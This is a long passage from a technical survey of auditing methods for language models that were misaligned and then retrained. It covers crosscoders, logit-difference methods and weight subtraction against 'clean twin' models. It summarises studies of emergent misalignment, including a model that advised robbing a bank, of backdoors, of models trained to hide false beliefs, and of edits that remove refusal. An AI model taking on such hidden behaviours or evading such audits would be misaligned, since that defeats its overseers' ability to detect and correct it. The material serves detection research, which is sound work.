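Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to pair up corresponding stretches of text. They trained on 100 million pairs of activations and reserved 5% of the features for one model or the other.

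To check the shared part of the dictionary, they translated a "sycophantic" direction from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it behave much as Llama did when steered with the original direction. Unlike the transplant by Drake and Eberstadt, this method didn't require common pretraining, because the dictionary matched Llama directions to Qwen directions.

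One of the features reserved for Qwen represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it let the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. Amplifying a Llama feature for American exceptionalism produced claims of US superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. An ordinary crosscoder found only one broad, less exclusive version of the Party feature and no counterpart to the American one. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the Party feature reappeared in all five repetitions of the comparison and the American one in four.

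Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether features reserved for one model were missing from the other. They fitted the best linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and used it to transfer each feature's direction to the other model. They then steered both models along these directions, and a judge model compared the effects. The effects differed completely more often for the reserved features than for the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder.

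The method has several drawbacks. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, it found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than ordinary crosscoders did, but it usually gave more false positives, including shared concepts marked as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that missing a feature is worse than checking too many. But a comparison can produce thousands of candidates, and as Anthropic points out, only a few of them may matter for safety. The method also reserves places for exclusive concepts even when the models don't differ enough to fill them.

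Even a correct result doesn't show where a feature came from. The developers may have trained it in deliberately, or the model may have learned it from its data. If an auditor compared a realigned model with an unrelated clean one, the misaligned stage would be one of many possible sources of the feature. Comparing the realigned model with a true clean twin would rule out most of the others.

The crosscoder could also miss the relevant change. Drake and Eberstadt describe the misalignment persona as existing before fine-tuning. If the misaligned stage only made a model use this persona more often, the persona might appear in the dictionary as a shared feature. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength for both models on a given input, so it can't directly record that one model used the feature more.

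### Comparing outputs

A model ends by assigning every token in its vocabulary a score, or *logit*, which it converts into a probability. If two models share a vocabulary, their outputs are numbered the same way, so the score for "whale" means the same thing in both, however different their internal coordinates are.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract these scores. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

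$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The method finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position and counts how often each token appears in these lists. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions in each, and lists of 100 tokens. The method found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the auditor across mixtures ranging from fine-tuning data alone to two parts ordinary text for each part of fine-tuning data.

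In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false beliefs about *reward models*, which score answers during training, and had then learned to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. The frequently raised tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to work out what the model believed about it.

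The choice of text also matters. Spanish or multilingual text brought up colour words related to a belief about answers in Spanish, but English text had not revealed this belief. Like ADL, the method works only if a backdoor leaves some trace on text without the trigger. In tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, it ranked a whale word first for the ordinary backdoor and 8,582nd for the suppressed one.

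Another approach is to exaggerate the difference while the model writes. According to Kocher and colleagues, *logit difference amplification*, which Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025, does this to make rare behaviours more frequent. In its simplest form, the model chooses each token from the scores

$$\ell_{\text{tuned}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{tuned}}-\ell_{\text{base}}).$$

For example, if fine-tuning raised a token's score from 1 to 1.5, then $\alpha=4$ raises it to 3.5. The auditor can then read whole answers instead of isolated tokens. But if fine-tuning made a behaviour only slightly more likely, the text may stop making sense before $\alpha$ is large enough for the behaviour to appear.

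Neither method requires a common ancestor, but the choice of reference model still matters. Two models pretrained separately also score ordinary text differently, and subtracting their scores leaves all of those differences in the result. With a clean twin as the reference, much more of the remaining difference should come from the misaligned stage.

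## What realignment leaves behind

Subtracting a clean twin is worthwhile only if the misaligned stage leaves something in the weights that corrective training doesn't remove. Most of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, because researchers can induce and reverse it with small datasets.

### From bad advice to a bad character

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law and other subjects. One of their models, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, responded to a user who needed money quickly with advice to rob a bank.

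One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so fine-tuning on it can fit the data better by making that character more active. The character's other habits then appear too.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for such characters inside GPT-4o. They picked out features that became more active after fine-tuning and steered the original model with each of them. The feature that caused the most misalignment responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and they call it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction also lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice, as their explanation predicts.

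This feature can reveal bad training data before the model's behaviour does. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the main test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An auditor should therefore take unusual activity in this feature seriously, even if the model behaves well.

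### How quickly behaviour recovers

Wang and colleagues then realigned the model trained on insecure code by training one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers to 44 test questions had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice.

Other measures recovered less fully. On a broader set of 179 prompts, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps. The copy realigned on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned on secure code. Its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its level in the original GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that corrective data from the original domain reverses the earlier fine-tuning, while data from another domain mainly stops the misalignment from spreading.

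The health advice probably did not keep the feature active. Adding the persona's direction raised the loss on almost all the datasets of correct advice, so training on correct advice should make the feature less active. A clean twin trained only on health advice might show less of the persona than the original GPT-4o does. But this result covers only one feature and one pair of datasets, and longer training might have removed the remaining activity.

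Recovery varied more in a study of newer OpenAI models, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained each model on correct answers to the same trivia questions or on secure code. The table gives harmfulness on 320 provocative prompts, from 0 (harmless) to 1.

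| Model | Original | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The largest model came close to its original score, but the smaller ones often did not. Only the score of the nano model trained on code rose during realignment, and the rise from 0.21 to 0.23 is not statistically significant. The nano models trained with a much lower learning rate than the others, so their size may not explain the weak recovery.

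For these scores, Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and counted only the most harmful, so a model that usually answers well but occasionally gives a harmful answer would still score badly.

They also asked the models to describe themselves, for example as good or evil. These descriptions usually matched the models' behaviour. But after realignment on trivia, the nano model rated its own misalignment at 0.14, close to the original model's 0.09, while its harmfulness was still 0.60. An auditor who relied on this self-rating would have missed most of the remaining problem.

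Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of recovery in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries). Every prompt had a good and a bad answer. They misaligned a model on the bad answers from one dataset, then realigned it on the good answers from the same or another dataset. They tested all 144 combinations on each of three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

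In most combinations, misaligned answers to 240 varied prompts fell to almost zero. Misalignment had spread most strongly to requests of the same kind as those in the training data, but the choice of corrective data made little difference. Models could even recover while training on the text that had misaligned them, if they learned to match an aligned model's probabilities for each token instead of the text itself.

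Askin and colleagues think recovery may be easy because the models had extensive safety training before the experiment. Their test counts an answer as misaligned only if a judge model rates it both clearly misaligned and coherent, so it could miss milder problems. But it shows that models with very different histories can behave almost identically after realignment, so testing their answers may not reveal which ones went through a misaligned stage.

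### Restored behaviour with the edit still in place

The best reason to look at the weights comes from an experiment with a known change. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters so that they stopped refusing harmful requests. They found a direction $d$ in the residual stream that goes with refusal, then changed every matrix that writes to the stream:

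$$W_{\text{edit}}=W-a\,dd^\top W.$$

With $a=1$, the matrix's output no longer has a component along $d$. For two of the models, they instead tuned $a$ for each layer. They then fine-tuned all the weights on a general dataset in which about one example in a thousand was a refusal.

The edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, and fine-tuning brought it back up to 61%. To see whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, Glass and colleagues defined $E=W_{\text{edit}}-W$ as the edit and $U=W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{edit}}$ as the change from fine-tuning. The fraction of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

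$$r=-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\|E\|^2},$$

where $\langle U,E\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If fine-tuning exactly undid the edit, $U$ would be $-E$ and $r$ would be 1. The highest value in any run was 0.0079.

Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gives $E+U$, and the part of this difference that lies along $E$ is $1-r$ times the edit. In every run, more than 99% of the edit therefore remained in the difference, even where most of the refusals had returned.

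Suppose, for example, that a model refuses when the sum of 200 weights is 1, and that one weight starts at 1 and the others at 0. An edit sets that weight to 0. Each weight affects the sum equally, so gradient descent raises all 200 by the same amount, and the sum returns to 1 when each has gained 0.005. The edited weight has then recovered only 0.5% of what it lost.

The example also shows why misalignment learned through training might leave a weaker trace than a manual edit. If gradient descent had lowered the sum from 1 to 0, it would have lowered every weight by 0.005. Corrective training would then raise every weight by 0.005, restoring the original weights exactly. Real corrective data doesn't mirror the harmful data this closely, but the more similar the two are, the more complete the reversal should be. This fits the finding that secure code undid the effects of insecure code better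 than health advice did.

The fraction $r$ also can't exceed the length of $U$ divided by the length of $E$, so a fine-tune that moves the weights only a little can't reverse much of a large edit. Size alone doesn't explain the result, though. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions, so it did act on the part of the matrices that the edit had changed. But that change had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original pattern of weights along $d$, so it mostly did something other than restore that pattern.

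Finding the edit in a model's weights does not show how the model behaves now. Glass and colleagues also trained the edited models with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The edit again stayed in place, but this time the refusal rate remained at 7%. They did not trace how refusals returned in the other models, or test whether refusal still depends on $d$.

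### The effect of answer length

Evidence of rapid realignment varies in reliability. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with LoRA, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a safe answer. Some runs began with the risky answers and others with the safe ones.

At first, Rao and colleagues needed only 40 safe examples to remove most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky answers again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the realigned model again.

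They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled. The evidence is clearest for the model's resistance to a second misaligned stage. The experiment shows that a difference in style between two datasets can look like a lasting change in alignment. It doesn't show that good data fails to restore behaviour, because they still describe realignment soon after the lengths were matched. If the corrective data in an audit has longer answers than the harmful data, some of the weight difference between the realigned model and its starting checkpoint may also reflect length.

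Rao and colleagues also tested an internal sign of misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) had reported that the LoRA weights turn sharply around the time misalignment appears. With $v_t$ for a LoRA vector at step $t$, one can measure such a turn as

$$\cos(v_{t-5}-v_t,\ v_{t+5}-v_t).$$

The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse direction. Rao and colleagues found a spike around step 200 of the first risky stage, but it did not coincide with a change in misalignment scores. In later stages, the value rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

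This is evidence against using a turn in the weights as an alarm. It is weaker evidence about whether a misaligned stage leaves a trace, because the measure compares each checkpoint only with its neighbours in the same run. A model could follow a smooth path and still end up at a different point in weight space from a model that never saw the risky answers.

### The starting checkpoint as a reference

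The conclusions a comparison can support depend on the reference model. For each of these five studies, the table lists the references and the nearest thing to a clean twin.

| Study | Main reference | Nearest to a clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | original GPT-4o | a model trained only on secure code, used for some behaviour scores |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | original GPT-4.1 models | none |
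| Askin and colleagues | the same model before realignment | none |
| Glass and colleagues | original and edited weights | unedited models with the same later training, used for behaviour |
| Rao and colleagues | nearby checkpoints in the same run | the run that began with safe answers, after its first stage |

The original model is a convenient reference because it already exists. But a realigned model has had two more stages of training, and only one of them was misaligned. With $\theta_{\text{start}}$ for the original weights, the difference splits into two parts:

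$$\theta_{\text{real}}-\theta_{\text{start}}=(\theta_{\text{real}}-\theta_{\text{twin}})+(\theta_{\text{twin}}-\theta_{\text{start}}).$$

The last bracket is the change that corrective training makes to a model that was never misaligned. This change may include new knowledge, a different style or weaker safety habits. An auditor who compares the realigned model with the original could mistake any of these for a trace of misalignment.

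The same problem affects comparisons of behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that any fine-tuning, harmful or not, can make a model hallucinate more, so they subtracted the scores of a model trained only on secure code when they compared broader kinds of misbehaviour. Vaugrante and colleagues had no such control, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.18 in the largest GPT-4.1 model could be left over from the wrong trivia answers or come from training on any trivia, right or wrong.

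The control runs of Glass and colleagues show how much the choice of reference model can matter. One of their models, SOLAR, originally refused 60% of harmful requests. After the edit and fine-tuning it refused 62%, so it had recovered completely compared with the original. But its clean twin, an unedited copy given the same fine-tuning, refused 79%, which is 17 percentage points more than the edited model.

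Comparing an edited model with the original can also overstate how much of the edit remains. In a second experiment, Glass and colleagues edited models to give shorter answers and then trained them by reinforcement learning. Afterward, one Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 77 tokens per answer, compared with 170 for the original. But the same training shortened the answers of an unedited copy to 131 tokens. The remaining effect of the edit is therefore 54 tokens when measured against this clean twin, rather than the 93 measured against the original.

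Glass and colleagues made these comparisons only for behaviour. In the weights, they could look for the edit directly because they had made it themselves. An auditor who doesn't know $E$ sees only $E+U$, in which the corrective training may account for most of the change. If $U_{\text{twin}}$ is the change that the same training makes to an unedited copy, subtracting the twin gives

$$E+(U-U_{\text{twin}}).$$

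The bracket still contains the seed noise and any changes that training made only to the edited model. In the refusal experiment, those changes could include the new route by which refusals came back. Comparing the trained model with the original would mix that route with everything else the model learned from the general dataset.

Rao and colleagues could make a similar comparison with the models they already have. One run trained a model on risky answers and then on safe ones. Its near twin is the other run's model at the end of the first stage, when it had trained only on safe answers. Both are LoRA versions of the same Qwen model, so their weights can be subtracted, although different random starting matrices would add noise.

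## When the clean twin must branch off: a worked design

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that subtracts a clean twin's weights from a realigned model's. Researchers have trained pairs of models that would allow this, but they compared the models' behaviour or activations instead.

Yang, Yan and colleagues came closest in *DANGERLENS* (2026). They trained one copy of a Qwen1.5 model on safe answers to 1,000 harmful requests. They trained another copy on harmful answers to the same requests, then gave it the same safety training. They did this three times at each of three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After training, both kinds of copy complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

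To look for a difference inside the models, Yang and colleagues translated activations into lists of the 20 tokens they most strongly pointed to. A judge model counted the words that named a harmful goal or a way to achieve one, such as "phishing". The realigned copies' lists contained more of these words on average at every model size. The gap was largest for the 4-billion-parameter model, at about one extra word in every nine lists. The realigned copies of this model were also easier to corrupt again. After 200 new harmful examples, they complied with 45% of requests and their twins with 33%, but the gap had disappeared by 800 examples.

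However, the twins skipped the harmful stage and got no other training in its place. With Yang and colleagues' batch sizes, the harmful stage took 250 training steps and the safety training took 16. The realigned copies therefore trained for about 17 times as many steps as their twins, which could explain part of the gap regardless of what the extra answers contained.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a better-matched reference, a model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain as the harmful data. Subtracting its activations cancels changes that come from the domain alone. But the other model in that subtraction is still misaligned. The missing experiment would take the difference in weights between a realigned model and a reference of this kind.

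### Five places to branch

A developer who wants to run this experiment must first choose which checkpoint to copy. The table compares the options.

| Branch point | Coordinates | Seed noise | Cost of each twin | Risk of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | Probably not shared | Largest | All of training | None, if the twin's data is clean |
| Early pretraining | Uncertain | Large | Most of training | Low |
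| Late pretraining | Mostly shared | Moderate | The rest of pretraining and all later stages | Depends on whether harmful text came earlier |
| Last checkpoint before the misaligned stage | Best available for a clean twin | Lowest for a clean twin | A harmless stage and all later stages | None from the misaligned stage |
| During or after the misaligned stage | Shared | Lower still | Lowest | Certain |

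The entries for coordinates and noise follow from the stability points of image classifiers and the power law for late branches of small language models. Branching later improves the coordinates, lowers the noise and uses less compute, so the twin should branch off as late as possible before the first harmful example.

After that point, the subtraction starts to remove what the auditor is looking for. Suppose that harmful training before the branch left a change $h_1$ in the weights, and harmful training after it added $h_2$. The realigned model contains both and the twin contains $h_1$, so apart from noise their difference is

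$$(h_1+h_2)-h_1=h_2.$$

If the twin branches off after the misaligned stage, $h_2$ is zero. The two models would then look almost identical, and the auditor could mistake this for a clean result.

The clean twin has to branch off before the model trains on the harmful data, which may be well before any harmful behaviour appears. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active before the model's answers changed. A developer who goes back to the last checkpoint that passed safety tests could therefore choose one that is already contaminated.

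### Misaligned data in fine-tuning

If the harmful data appeared only in fine-tuning, the clean twin can branch from the model that the fine-tuning stage started from, which developers usually keep. Branching earlier would take more compute and add noise without making the twin any cleaner.

Sometimes the harmful examples start in the middle of a stage. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the first harmful example comes at step 5,400. The twin should branch off at step 5,000 and repeat the next 400 steps on the same data as the original run. Hardware randomness will make the twin differ slightly from the original by step 5,400, but that is much better than branching at step 6,000, after 600 contaminated steps.

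### Misaligned data in pretraining

If the harmful text is in the pretraining data, the clean twin must branch off earlier, because the text's effects can outlast later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that pretraining text about AI still affected a model's alignment after post-training. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code did not remove the effects either.

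In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) show how to build a matched pair for this case. They made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, another on text about harmful requests and safe responses, and the rest on other kinds of text. All six then went through the same instruction training, after which their scores for refusal, capability and instruction following were within about a point of each other.

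The copies diverged in the next stage, when Lu and colleagues trained them on human-style preferences for helpful answers. This training made all of them refuse fewer harmful requests, but the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy previously trained on web text and by 24.0 in the one previously trained on safety text. An auditor could run the same kind of test on a realigned model and its twin by training both on new data and checking whether they change by the same amount.

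Most of the protection disappeared when the safety text was followed by another 500 million tokens of web text. The same 500 million tokens of safety text also protected less after longer pretraining. The protection was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier pretraining, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion, although the 3.0 figure is smaller than its variation between seeds. Harmful text from early in a long pretraining run might therefore leave a weak trace, and this is also the case where the twins are noisiest. Lu and colleagues tested safety text and measured behaviour, so the effect of harmful text on the weights might be different.

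The compute needed for each twin varies just as much. In a run of 4 trillion tokens, a twin that branches off 500 million tokens before the end repeats about 0.01% of pretraining. If the harmful text starts halfway through, each twin has to repeat 2 trillion tokens.

Harmful material is often scattered throughout web text, so there is no clear point in training where it first appears. A clean twin would then have to branch off near the random initial weights and train on filtered text, and its hidden units would probably not correspond to the original model's. Weight subtraction is so a poor choice even for a developer who can afford to train the twin. Comparing the two models' outputs, or using a crosscoder, would make better use of the twin.

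Branching off late and filtering only the remaining text would take less compute. The difference in weights would then show what the later harmful text added. But if the model had already learned most of the harmful pattern before the branch, the difference could be close to zero, so a small difference would not rule out that the model had learned the pattern.

### The protocol

The steps below are for a misaligned stage in fine-tuning.

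1. Save everything at the branch point: the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the data order, and the chat template.
2. Give the twin a harmless stage of the same length in place of the misaligned one, with the same prompts in the same order.
3. Put both models through the same corrective stage, with the same data and settings.
4. Train several more twins with different seeds, and subtract the twins from one another to measure the noise.
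5. Blend the realigned model with each twin, and measure the loss and the share of misaligned answers along the line.
6. Run weight matching, and check that it leaves every hidden unit in its original position.
7. Compare the weight difference with directions chosen in advance.

The harmless stage keeps both twins on the same learning-rate schedule. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, and the misaligned stage takes up the first 400. The realigned model then begins its corrective training at 60% of the initial rate. A twin that skipped the first stage would begin at 100%, and would change more in response to the same data.

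Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, controlled these details in a study of how to clean up harmful medical data. Every version of the model trained for 857 steps, even when Epifano had deleted some examples. Each random seed set the same adapter initialisation and data order in every version, so he could compare matching runs. When he replaced harmful answers with correct ones, he asked for the same format and tone and a length within 25% of the original. Matching the length avoids the problem Rao and colleagues found.

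Epifano also decided in advance how large a difference would count. He called a result *equivalent* only if its whole confidence interval lay within a set margin, and *unresolved* if the data were inconclusive. For instance, deleting a quarter of the harmful examples lowered misalignment by 1.7 percentage points, but the result was unresolved because the interval ran from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0, and the margin was 1.85 points either way. An auditor who finds no trace should apply the same standard before calling a realigned model clean.

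The number of twins limits how strong the evidence can be. The auditor scores the realigned model and each of its $m$ twins, for example by how far the model's weights lie along a chosen direction. If the misaligned stage had no effect and the models differed only by chance, the realigned model would have the highest score with probability $1/(m+1)$. With five twins that is 17%, and it takes 19 twins to reach 5%. Fewer are enough if the auditor can assume the noise is normally distributed.

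The barrier in misaligned answers uses the same formula as the loss barrier, with the share of misaligned answers in place of the loss. It could reveal a harmful habit that neither endpoint shows. Suppose misbehaviour is proportional to $h(1-c)$, where $h$ is the strength of the habit and $c$ the strength of whatever suppresses it. The realigned model has $h=c=1$ and the twin has $h=c=0$, so neither misbehaves. Their midpoint has $h=c=0.5$, which gives $h(1-c)=0.25$. If a real blend misbehaved when neither endpoint did, it would suggest that corrective training had suppressed the habit without removing it. The auditor should count only coherent answers and report how many there were, because a blend can also fail by producing nonsense.

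If the twins share coordinates, weight matching should leave the units in their original order, as it did for the fine-tuned transformers of Kwok and colleagues. To test that the algorithm can detect a reordering, the auditor can shuffle one twin's units and check that matching puts them back. If matching moves some units in an unshuffled twin, those units may be idle or nearly identical, which makes them easy to mismatch. If it moves many active units, the subtraction is unsafe. The check covers only the order of units, so it could miss small rotations inside attention heads.

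Comparing activations also requires giving both models the same text in the same chat template. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) examines the common practice of running a chat model with its template and the base model without one. This mismatch made the change seem to involve 2.0 to 3.9 times as many directions. Using one template for both removed this error, but the difference still aligned only weakly with the known refusal direction (cosine 0.18 to 0.39). Also subtracting the change on control prompts raised the cosine to between 0.50 and 0.86, depending on the model.

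### When the control is not clean

The protocol works only if the harmless stage is actually harmless. Correct answers to the same prompts are the obvious choice for this stage, since they keep the topic and format constant. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 controls of this kind. Their misalignment scores changed by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for models trained on the harmful answers. But the score of one control, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code, rose by 0.275, which is above the average for models trained on harmful data. No other control's score rose by more than 0.090.

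Behaviour that is good in one setting can also be wrong in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), all the training examples were appropriate in their own domain, but the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% after fine-tuning. Reading through the harmless data is therefore not enough to show that it will produce a clean twin.

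In 2026, a researcher accidentally discovered a contaminated control. The plan was to take a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misaligned by bad medical advice, train it on 10,000 benign conversations, and look for what remained. The control was the original Qwen model trained only on those conversations, which makes it a clean twin without a substitute stage. In the first test, the control gave misaligned answers 4.65% of the time, compared with 3.28% for the realigned model.

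The cause was partly a *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. If nobody supplies one, Qwen's template adds a sentence that introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. This sentence was therefore in all 10,000 training examples and in the test. On a larger set of 26 questions, the control gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the identity sentence and 2.1% without it. The original model gave none in either case. The gap appeared with all three training seeds, although three of the questions accounted for nearly half of it.

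The default prompt explains when the misalignment was strongest, but not what caused it. Some of the benign conversations contained older replies that may have been mildly harmful. The long fine-tune might also have undone some of the model's earlier safety training. The researcher did not test either explanation.

Weight subtraction would have hidden this problem from the auditor. Both models trained on the same benign conversations, so anything harmful they learned from those conversations would largely cancel. If a harmless stage contaminated only the twin, the difference would contain the twin's misalignment with a minus sign. Comparing the twins with one another would not reveal the fault in either case, because they would all share it.

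Before subtracting any weights, the auditor should test every twin and the realigned model against the branch point, using the default system prompt, no system prompt and several other system prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model, trained on insecure code and then on benign conversations, that gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time but did so more often when the system prompt mentioned coding.

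It would also help to train two groups of twins, one on correct answers to the original prompts and one on unrelated ordinary data. Training on correct answers might make a twin better behaved than the branch point, and part of the weight difference would then reflect that improvement. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the harmful answers with correct ones, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 19.5%, while deleting the same examples lowered it only to 26.8%. A trace that appears in the weight difference against both groups is more likely to come from the misaligned stage.

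### A small trace in a million dimensions

Even with clean twins, the trace may be much smaller than the noise. Suppose that a model has a million weights, that the misaligned stage left a trace $s$ of norm 1, and that each model contains independent random noise of norm 5. The difference is

$$\Delta=s+n_{\text{real}}-n_{\text{twin}}.$$

Independent random vectors in a million dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their squared norms add up. The noise in the difference has norm

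$$\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7.07,$$

and the squared norm of the whole difference is about $50+1=51$. The trace makes up only 2% of it.

But suppose that the auditor knows the direction of the trace. Noise that spreads evenly over a million directions contributes little to any one of them. Along the known direction, its typical size is

$$\frac{7.07}{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.007,$$

while the trace contributes 1. It therefore stands out by a factor of about 140, although it is a tiny part of the total.

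A rough guess at the direction would also work. If the auditor's direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with the trace, the trace contributes 0.05, which is still seven times the typical noise. The "evil" vectors of Fierro and Roger are such guesses. They might detect a residue even if the misaligned stage taught a somewhat different kind of bad behaviour, provided that real noise behaved as it does in this example.

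### Searching without a direction

If the auditor has no direction to test, the difference itself is a poor estimate of the trace's direction, because the cosine between them is only $1/\sqrt{51}\approx 0.14$. Looking for unusually large entries also fails, because an evenly spread trace changes each weight by about 0.001, while the noise changes it by about 0.007. Trying random directions is no better, because the trace's projection on each is typically 0.001. Searching for the direction with the largest projection returns the difference itself, which is 98% noise.

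The trace also raises the norm of the difference from 7.07 to 7.14. With perfectly even noise, the norm would vary by only about 0.005 from run to run, so this increase would be detectable. Real training runs are unlikely to be so regular, and even a detectable increase would not show what the trace does.

More twins help less than one might expect. Averaging $m$ twins reduces their noise, but not the noise in the realigned model:

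$$\sqrt{25+\frac{25}{m}}.$$

Using ten twins reduces the noise from 7.07 to 5.24, but it stays above 5 however many twins are used. The trace therefore makes up at most 1/26, or about 4%, of the squared norm.

A developer who can repeat the misaligned stage has a better option. Train two realigned models and two twins, all with independent noise, and form the differences $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. If both contain the same trace, then

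$$\Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2\approx 1\pm 0.05.$$

Without a trace, the product would be $0\pm 0.05$, so two pairs are enough to detect a repeatable trace of unknown direction. Recovering the direction would require averaging about 50 pairs to bring the noise down to the size of the trace. The product would also detect any other repeatable difference in the training data, which is another reason to match the harmless stage closely.

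An auditor with only one realigned model can still search for structure. Suppose the million weights form a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the trace links one input direction to one output direction. It then has a single singular value of 1. The same matrix filled with the noise has a largest singular value of only about

$$2\times 0.00707\times\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx 0.45,$$

so the trace would be the strongest singular direction of the difference. This helps to explain why *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the dominant singular direction of each weight-difference matrix. It found that behaviours planted by fine-tuning are concentrated there.

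The method fails if the trace is more spread out. If the trace were divided evenly over 100 pairs of directions, its strength in each would be 0.1, and the noise would hide it. Corrective training might cause this by removing the strongest part of the harmful change and leaving weaker parts.

### Why real noise is uneven

Training noise is larger in some directions in weight space than in others, because each training step follows a gradient that depends on the inputs and the model's errors. Two runs on similar data are therefore likely to differ most in the directions that this data affects, and a trace of misaligned training may lie in the same directions.

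Suppose all the noise falls within a smaller set of directions that includes the direction of the trace. The typical noise along the trace is then much larger:

| Directions that carry the noise | Noise along the trace | Size of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 1 |

In the last case, chance could easily produce a projection as large as the trace. But if the trace lay outside those 100 directions, it would be easier to detect than the original calculation suggests.

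The only measurement so far is less extreme. Glass and colleagues found a 2.9-fold excess along their refusal direction. With that excess, the noise in the example would have a typical size of 0.02 along the trace, still well below 1. But they measured the whole update, including what the training was meant to teach, so seed noise could follow a different pattern.

Random directions are therefore too easy a test. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses them as a control for activation differences, but also compares against models fine-tuned on secure code and recommends setting thresholds with models known to be clean. For weights, the differences between clean twins can set the threshold.
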